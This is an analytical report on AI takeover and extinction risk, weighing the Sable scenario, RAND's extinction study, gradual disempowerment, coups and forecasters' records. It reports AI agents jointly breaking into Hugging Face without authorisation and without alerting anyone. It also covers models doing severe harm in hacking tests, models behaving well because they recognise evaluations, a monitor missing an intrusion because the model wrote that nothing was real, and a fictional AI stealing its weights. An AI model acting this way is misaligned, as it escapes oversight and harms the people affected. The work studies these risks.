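Cotra, writing in a personal capacity after the investigation, said the Hugging Face attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She thought that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until it controlled the development of later systems.

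Arguing from this attack to a takeover is an extrapolation, like extending a curve of time horizons, but nobody has a way to measure how far apart the two are. The attack shows that agents can cooperate on a large unauthorised project for several days. A takeover would also require them to keep a shared goal after their tasks ended, deceive people who were looking for them, and fight back when those people responded. The OpenAI agents showed little sign of this. After Hugging Face had them locked out, one that was still running mistook the failure for an overloaded service and decided to wait.

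That is only mildly reassuring. A large share of the agents had stopped simultaneously the day before, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, so the lockout was a weak test. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. The agents had made little effort to avoid being noticed.

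The extrapolation could prove too pessimistic if better training removes the behaviour. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, and measured how often models did something severely harmful. The rate was 21% for Opus 4.6, 39% for Opus 4.8 and 82% for Mythos 5. It then fell to 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, whereas extending the earlier trend would have predicted a rate close to 100%. These rates are still far too high, though the software running the exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

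Anthropic thinks it can partly explain the improvement. It had developed training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but left them out of the final Mythos 5, partly because employees found the version without them more usable. It now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

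The extrapolation could also prove too optimistic, because more capable systems may be better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. If they knew, their good behaviour is weaker evidence that they are safe. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a safe model passes her test 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 30% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 77%. If a dangerous model can recognise the test and pass as often as a safe one, the probability stays at 50%.

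Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour, though. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after correctly describing their surroundings as simulated. These models might behave better in the real world than in the test, as long as they could tell the two apart, which Mythos 5 had failed to do.

A system can also mislead its overseers unintentionally. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring programs on the record of the Mythos 5 intrusion, the program flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the program flagged about half of the actions.

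A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because incidents can go undetected for months. When METR (2026) reviewed Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it judged the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions "very low but not negligible", and said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. An early version of the model had broken into an outside system during a test in January, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August.

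## Whether advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower everyone

The break-ins of 2026 were far less severe than a war on humanity. A future AI trying to take control would still have to overpower human resistance, and people would have to be unable to recover. Both conditions are easier to defend for disempowerment than for extinction, because extinction would require the deaths of even people on remote islands and aboard submarines.

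### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares devote three chapters of their book to a fictional AI called Sable. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the plot. Sable gets past its safety guardrails, steals a copy of its own weights and runs it where nobody is watching. It gains access to laboratories and starts a pandemic that lasts for years. After improving itself into a full superintelligence, it invents microscopic factories that build copies of themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and sends probes into space.

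In the book's online answer to *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the most likely outcome is that an AI consumes the Earth's resources for its own purposes and wipes out humanity in the process.

They don't offer the story as a prediction. In the book's online *Resources for Part II*, they point out that each turn of a plot can be plausible while the whole sequence is very unlikely. They claim that the outcome is easier to predict than the path. In their answer to *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they compare this to playing chess against Stockfish. A weaker player can't foresee Stockfish's moves but can easily foresee that it will win.

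The comparison assumes that the two sides start with equal pieces. Stockfish can't win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. A new AI would have a great deal of knowledge but no territory, factories or soldiers, so whether it would win depends on how easily it could turn knowledge into resources. Chess also has known rules, whereas an inventor of new technology has to find out by experiment what works. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to need few experiments, because it would use simulations and get far more out of existing data. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a lot, but doubts that it would make self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than humans.

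He also treats the obstacles in Sable's way as things people could strengthen. Better security would make it harder to steal the weights or get into a laboratory, and cheap AI models could continuously check a more capable system's outputs and memory for signs of a plot. That monitoring might not work on Sable, which reasons in raw numbers instead of words. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes on a video version of the story, says the most powerful current models don't reason this way but plausibly could within a few years. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied mainly on what the agents had written.

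Kraus's strongest criticism is that nobody in the story reacts. At the start, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, long perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus thought this implausible in December 2025, and events have mostly supported him. By the time researchers proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026, outside investigators had already published accounts of several break-ins by AI agents. But OpenAI didn't notice the Hugging Face attack while it was happening.

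In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to such complaints that Sable has many other options and that their case rests on the book's earlier arguments. They invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which things go well, and predict that its AI will be unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. This is a fair defence, but it means that the story adds little evidence of its own. Anyone who doubts the earlier arguments about how much power intelligence brings has no new reason to change their mind.

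### Marcus's objection

Marcus says that even if a machine were superintelligent, wanted to take over and couldn't be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence together lead to human extinction. He says he has never seen anyone do this "with nuance and sophistication". He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's attempt the best so far, but finds its account of extinction weak. He had reviewed their book for the Times Literary Supplement a year earlier. The review, which he introduced in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* with the advice "Don't panic. Don't dismiss", took the book's details seriously but judged its argument flawed.

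He complains that people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work, although they are in effect imagining a war between humans and machines. Josh Marshall agrees in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, writing that most of these people know very little about the fields in which they expect the extinction event to begin.

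Humans are hard to exterminate. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time. The paper still treats some possible catastrophes as large enough to do this.

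Marcus asks for the detailed path that Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can give. If a superintelligence would use methods that people can't foresee, the lack of a convincing plan doesn't show that none exists. But that lack isn't a reason to expect extinction either, and a forecast of near certainty needs positive support. The objection is strong against Yudkowsky and Soares but weaker against Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction above 10% and can accept that it probably won't happen. Marcus's own forecast that extinction won't happen by 2030 also needs more support than the absence of a plan, and it rests partly on his view that superintelligence isn't close.

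### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), a study by the American think tank RAND, examines whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. The collapse of civilisation doesn't count if anyone survives. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

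RAND looked at three dangers that people already consider existential. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's conclusions.

| Threat | What extinction would require | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Effects severe enough to kill people everywhere, although they are widely dispersed | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pandemic | Creating and spreading a disease, then reaching communities that had isolated themselves | Unable to say whether extinction is likely, or to rule it out |
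| Deliberate overheating of the planet | Industrial production on a very large scale, hidden from international monitoring | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear what AI would contribute |

Killing everyone would be difficult largely because there are so many people. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and even a survival rate of one in a million would leave about 8,000. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He also thinks none of the three catastrophes could kill everyone by accident, because someone or something would have to keep pursuing the survivors after society had collapsed.

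Vermeer's team set out to show that no AI extinction scenario held up, but could not. They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. They thought it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and that several threats together might cause extinction where one alone would not.

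The four requirements also matter for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that many paths lead to the same end, because having many paths adds much less to the risk if they all depend on the same few requirements. Suppose an AI has 50 independent ways to kill everyone, each with a 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 92%, even though any single story is probably wrong. But if all 50 also require the AI to manage without people, and there is only a 30% chance that it can, the total falls to 28%.

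### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, disputed the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that an AI could win without killing everyone. It could take control first, and would then have unlimited time to do whatever it wanted with people. Governments have carried out genocides with simple technology once their victims were in their power.

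If this is right, two of RAND's findings matter much less. The 800,000 survivors of a pandemic would be a serious problem for an attacker that is running out of time, but not for one that already governs the planet. The AI also wouldn't need to aim for extinction. Humans have driven many species to extinction just by using the land they lived on, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to treat humans in much the same way. RAND's other requirements still apply, because an AI can't take over the planet without controlling physical systems, and it needs people or machines to maintain them. The dispute is then about whether AI could take control.

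Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki provide a way to keep these claims apart in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026. They break a catastrophe into stages:

1. AI creates a hazard.
2. The hazard has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. Civilisation suffers a catastrophe.
6. People can neither preserve nor rebuild what they need for a viable future.

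Each stage needs its own evidence. The Hugging Face attack reached the second stage before the company locked the agents out. It is plausible to extrapolate from this attack to larger and more harmful ones by more capable agents. But predicting that such attacks would end in extinction also requires reasons to think that people would fail to contain the damage and never recover from it, and the attack provides very little evidence about that.

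The Sienickis don't estimate a probability, and they say that many of the proposed scenarios depend on abilities no AI has yet demonstrated. They argue that an AI short of superintelligence could also be dangerous, since it can be hard to control if people use it widely or connect it to important decisions. Grey and Segerie call a disaster catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but people can recover from it, as Europe did after the Black Death killed a third of its inhabitants. According to research they cite, a permanent collapse of civilisation is possible but extremely unlikely.

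### Defenders with AI of their own

Many takeover stories give the attacker advanced technology and leave everyone else with roughly what they have today. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises *AI 2027* for this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the scenario's "race" ending, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months filling empty land with factories and solar panels before everyone dies. Buterin concedes that some of the defences he proposes look unrealistic on a short timescale, but argues that a world that can build Consensus-1 has technology far beyond today's, which the defenders could use too.

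This works only if the defenders' AI systems are on their side. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody would know how to steer any of them well enough, so the systems would cooperate with each other and leave humans out. Kraus answers that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that AI systems might collude, because hundreds of agents cooperated and none alerted a human. Nearly all of them were copies of one prototype, so the attack is a good reason not to use copies of an AI to defend against it, but weaker evidence about how systems from rival companies would behave.

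An AI might also prefer a deal to a fight. One contributor to the discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* points out that war usually leaves both sides worse off than trade does. People's interests often conflict too, but they mostly bargain.

Suppose the world's resources are worth 100, an AI has a 70% chance of winning a war for all of them, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 60 to the AI and 20 to humanity, so both would be better off with any peaceful division that gave the AI between 60 and 80. Now suppose the AI has a 99% chance of winning and each side would lose only 1 by fighting. A deal is still possible, but war is now worth 98 to the AI, so the deal would leave humans with at most 2% of the world's resources. Economic reasoning about war therefore gives some grounds to expect that people would survive, but much weaker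 grounds for expecting them to stay in charge.

Deals are also hard to make when one side is quickly getting stronger. Humans would have little reason to trust an AI that could break the agreement a year later, and good reason to shut it down while they still could. Knowing this, the AI would have a reason to act first. Bargaining would be more promising if AI capabilities grew more slowly, because neither side would have to fear a sudden shift in power.

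### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their future without any AI trying to take it. It starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly out of need. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. If an institution treats these people badly enough, they can strike, emigrate, disobey or spend their money elsewhere. This leverage makes their votes and legal rights more secure.

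AI that does human work more cheaply would weaken citizens' leverage over their governments. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages loses money if it neglects schools and hospitals, because its workforce becomes less productive. If it later got most of its revenue from a handful of companies whose AI systems do nearly all the work, it would lose much less revenue by neglecting schools and much more by upsetting those companies. Countries that live mainly on oil illustrate the danger, since their rulers often have less need to answer to their citizens.

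This could happen without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that lets AI make decisions faster, and a country that protects human jobs may fear falling behind one that doesn't. Changes in different parts of society can also reinforce each other. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for rules that favour it, while AI-made news and entertainment affect what voters ask for. Grey and Segerie stress that such risks don't require any individual AI system to misbehave. They also describe *enfeeblement*, in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, making it harder every year to take that work back.

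Critics can point out that leverage doesn't come only from work. Retired people produce little, yet they own property and vote in large numbers, and governments avoid offending them. If ordinary people owned shares in the companies that ran the AI, they could live on the income and keep their influence. This is possible, but pensioners are an imperfect precedent, because the courts and police that protect their savings are made up of working people who expect to retire themselves. Shares in AI companies are also much less evenly spread than votes, so widespread ownership would probably require a deliberate policy, which people would be wise to adopt while they still had leverage.

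Another objection is that well-aligned AI would solve the problem. An AI that served its user could warn her that she was giving away too much control and help her organise with others to keep it. But an AI that faithfully serves a company would help the company beat its competitors, including by replacing its staff. Even if every system did what its owner wanted, the combined result could be one that hardly anybody wanted, as with traffic jams and arms races. Aligned AI would make it easier for people to see the problem and negotiate a solution, but it wouldn't guarantee that they did.

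The argument is weakest in claiming that disempowerment would be permanent. As the Sienickis point out, handing decisions to AI isn't disempowerment if people keep the right to decide, have something to replace the AI with and can change the arrangement. Societies have often reversed bad trends after putting up with them for decades. Gradual disempowerment would be existential only if it also removed the means of reversal, for example because AI systems enforced the laws and nobody else knew how to run essential services. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect human influence to decline, but less reason to expect that people would notice too late to do anything about it.

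### A small group in control of AI

A small group of people could use obedient AI to take power from everyone else. This counts as an existential risk only if nobody could ever remove them, which is why Grey and Segerie include an unremovable totalitarian regime in the category.

Even the most brutal rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders. As *Liberty by Design* explains, institutions often avoid illegal acts because employees might refuse to take part or tell the public. Most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under a direct order, which limits what a commander planning a coup can do. A commander with a fully automated army wouldn't have to persuade any soldiers.

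This check is stronger when a plot needs more people. Suppose each person who learns of a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot that needs 1,000 people then has about one chance in 23,000 of staying secret. If AI can do the work of all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 90%. Real conspirators aren't independent, and they choose accomplices they trust, so the true difference would be smaller but would still help the plotters a great deal.

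Progress on alignment doesn't remove this danger, because the AI would be doing what the people in charge of it intended. It could even make the danger worse, since a more reliably obedient system would be a better tool for them. Developers could instead train AI to refuse clearly illegal orders and let outsiders check that it had no hidden loyalty to its makers or to a head of state. Achieving this is much the same technical problem as inner alignment, but the people in charge of the training may not want it solved.

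The main reasons to doubt that anyone could seize power permanently are that other people would have AI too and that dictatorships don't last. A coup in one country wouldn't defeat foreign governments, and a company with an AI a few months ahead of its rivals might not be able to beat them either. Past dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died or his supporters deserted him. AI could weaken some of these limits, because automated police wouldn't desert. But it wouldn't by itself protect the regime from foreign rivals, so a group that controlled one country would control humanity's future only if it had an overwhelming lead or the other powers had fallen in the same way.

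This route needs fewer assumptions about AI than a takeover by AI itself, because the system doesn't have to develop its own goals or deceive its makers. It relies instead on human ambition, which is common. It is also easier for sceptics to accept. Marcus, for example, already worries about the concentration of power in AI companies.

### How soon each route could lead to catastrophe

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that present systems aren't capable of making humanity lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, concealment, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The Hugging Face agents showed some ability to get into such systems, but did little to conceal themselves or to resist when people shut them out.

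| Route | Rise in capability | Adoption | Fit with the next few years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Must be fast | Can be limited to AI companies and a few other institutions | Possible if AI research speeds itself up strongly |
| Extinction soon after a takeover | Must be very fast, including in robotics | Needs machines that can replace human maintenance | Poor, though it can't be ruled out |
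| Gradual disempowerment | Can be slow | Must eventually be very wide, but can be slow | Could begin, but is unlikely to become permanent |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Fast if one group is to outstrip all rivals | Can be limited to armed forces, police and government | Possible in one country, much harder worldwide |

Extinction would probably take longer than takeover because the infrastructure an AI runs on needs maintenance. Suppose an AI needs 100 million versatile robots to run mines, power stations and chip factories without people, and starts with 100,000. The number of robots would have to double about ten times, which would take ten years if it doubled every year, or two and a half years if it doubled every three months. An AI that wanted to keep running would have good reason to keep people alive until then, and could pay, deceive or threaten them into working for it.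 A separate RAND paper warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", but it also predicts that the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings.

Christiano's three-year forecast of a takeover is easier to defend than a forecast that everyone will be dead by 2030, because the second forecast requires all of his assumptions plus either a very fast transformation of the physical economy or a superintelligence that doesn't care whether it survives.

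Gradual disempowerment doesn't need an intelligence explosion, and slow adoption may even make it more likely, because a slow change never gives people an obvious moment to object. But slow adoption also postpones it. If generative AI's share of American working hours doubled every two years from its August 2024 level of 0.5–3.5%, it would reach half between 2032 and 2037, and people would still be doing much of the work. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless people change course. He thinks complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, but his five-year estimate applies only to AI's capability.

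The normal-technology thesis is therefore a much stronger argument against a sudden takeover than against gradual disempowerment, which could unfold over the decades that Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to take to spread. Slow diffusion offers only partial protection against a coup, because a government can automate its army long before most businesses have changed how they work. Some decisions about the slower routes will also come early. For instance, a law that keeps humans in command of the armed forces will be easier to pass and enforce while the armed forces still consist mostly of humans.

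## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and the forecasters' record

Hubinger and Christiano each gave their own estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Researchers have also surveyed thousands of people for their estimates, and the results depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, where Katja Grace works, ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024 of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 round, which 2,778 people answered. Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The general question was how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version counted only cases caused by human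 inability to control AI, and the third added a 100-year limit to the general question.

The median answer was 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the other two. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, though the inconsistency is smaller than the medians make it look. Of those asked about losing control, 51% gave at least 10%, compared with 47% of those asked the general question. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, that small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

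Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. For all occupations, the 50% date was 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. The question format also shifted the 50% date for tasks, which was 17 years away when respondents gave a year for a set probability and 34 years away when they gave a probability for a set year.

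Some people may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes an experiment in which researchers gave people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual format. AI Impacts replies that this effect has appeared only once, and that someone whose real guess was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. This is a fair defence of the median, but beliefs that can change so much with the format of the question aren't firm.

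People who volunteer for such a survey may not be typical either. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. The invitation gave the subject as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, and most people who started the survey finished it. The median estimate was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. So enthusiasts for AI safety can't account for the result, but much of the support for the 5% figure comes from people who have barely considered the question.

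The 85% who didn't respond could still change the median. In a separate question that everyone received, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as extinction. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have said the same, the median for the whole group would be below 5%. Non-respondents would need to be only slightly less worried than respondents to bring the median below 5%, but much less worried to bring it close to zero.

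The surveys are of limited use for judging near-term claims because the only time limit in the extinction questions was 100 years. They also don't separate extinction from disempowerment. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date for machines that could do every task moved 13 years earlier, but the median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. If researchers had accepted the argument that haste makes AI more dangerous, one might have expected these numbers to rise.

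### Superforecasters and specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, including specialists in particular dangers and *superforecasters*, who have proven records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The participants debated their forecasts and tried to persuade each other. According to figures Grace and colleagues quote, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI specialist gave 3%, and the median specialist in existential risk in general gave 4.75%. The questions covered only extinction, which is one reason to expect lower figures than in the AI Impacts surveys.

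The groups also disagreed about other dangers. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* reports that superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, while specialists put it at 6%. But the groups largely agreed about global warming. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that they made similar forecasts where there was clear past data, and disagreed only about events that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war.

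To find out why people disagree so much about AI, the institute later brought together 22 people for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Some were worried specialists and the others were sceptics, mainly superforecasters. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. They also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and that might change their minds, but they could expect one of the best they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

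The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, such as by causing extinction or a large fall in population, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such harm.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the latest results on catastrophe, from a survey in May and June 2026. The experts estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They gave one estimate for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world in which it can match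 or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | No limit | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
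| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die, if AI progress is slow | By 2030 | 0.08% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die, if AI progress is rapid | By 2030 | 1% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die, if AI progress is slow | By 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die, if AI progress is rapid | By 2100 | 10% |

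The panel's figures for 2030 are the closest of these to the near-term claims. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert thought there was only about a 1% chance of mass death from AI by then. This is far below Christiano's even odds of a takeover within three years, but the two don't directly conflict because they cover different events. The panel's question included a disaster that killed a billion people without ending civilisation, but not a takeover that left most people alive.

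An overall probability would also require the chance that progress will be rapid, which is easy to get wrong. The panel's experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario. They predicted 23%, which the panel's first report seemed to present as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert could expect 23% of her colleagues to choose that scenario and still be almost certain that it wouldn't happen. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the difference, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

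### How forecasters have done on AI progress

None of these forecasts of extinction can be scored yet, but many forecasts about AI's abilities can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* identifies four misses on AI progress in the 2022 tournament. In one, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. The other three concerned benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four, superforecasters gave what happened an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

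On the Olympiad, the specialists gave the true outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. On the three benchmarks, the ratios ranged from 2.2 to 3.5. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably explains all four, so together they provide little more evidence than one result would.

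The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 settled questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The forecasters therefore didn't underestimate new technology in general.

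Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple program that extended current trends. Even the group's median forecast, which was much more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, didn't clearly beat it. Critics say the early AI dates rely too much on extrapolation, but this result is a good argument for taking trends seriously over two or three years. The argument is weaker over longer periods, and many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which makes a trend line hard to beat.

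More recent forecasts have also mostly been too slow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, from late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader objected that the leap was smaller than it looked, because 33% meant solving five of 15 problems and earlier models had already solved three between them. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median, given in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had finished, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

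The largest errors were in mathematics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 round had been more cautious, giving a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of that kind, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI solved one in September 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that a few months earlier, leading human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening in 2026 at 5%. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well for other subjects seem to fail for it. Alexander isn't a neutral judge, since he co-wrote *AI 2027*.

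People who follow AI closely have made better forecasts, though not on every question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* graded forecasts from 421 people, most of whom had worked in or studied AI. Half of them expected machines to be better than humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as extinction.

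| Measure, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Fixing real software faults | 88% | 81% |
| Simple computer use | 60% | 73% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

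The forecasters were close on several benchmarks, but their forecasts were much too low for revenue and too high for public concern. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. A year of good benchmark forecasts therefore couldn't show which group was right about when such machines will arrive, partly because two people can expect the same scores but disagree about what they mean.

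Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421, but within weeks her forecasts for 2026 proved too low. She sharply raised her forecast for time horizons. She had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, and for a while she was inclined to agree, but by March it seemed about right to her again. In her post for Planned Obsolescence (2026), she still called full automation a tall order because it also requires research judgement and creativity. But she wrote that for the first time she could see no solid trend that ruled it out in the near term.

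Daniel Kokotajlo probably has the best-known record among people who expect superintelligence soon. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well. This counts in his favour, but the scenario is famous partly because it succeeded. If 100 people write scenarios and each has a 5% chance of looking prescient by luck, about five of them will look prescient. A second success, with *AI 2027*, would be better evidence because Kokotajlo was already well known when he published it.

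In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and new data later raised the grade. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

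### Predictions that came too early

Some well-known predictions have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions. Geoffrey Hinton expected radiologists to be obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The head of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, and the head of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce by the same year. The site is unsigned, and it picks the most publicized predictions. These are likely to be among the boldest, so its 20% success rate doesn't apply to AI forecasts in general.

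Hinton was wrong by many years about a whole profession, and radiologists still have jobs. The prediction about code was closer. By September 2026, Narayanan said that many software teams had more or less reached that point. Todd found that AI company leaders were usually only a little too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026. What they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. He has an interest in this conclusion because he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but he also scored his own forecasts and found several too slow.

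In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written when progress looked disappointing, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled having seen good reasons to think that AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August of that year. GPT-5 had just managed about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February, by METR's central estimate, so the aggressive case was wrong by about six months.

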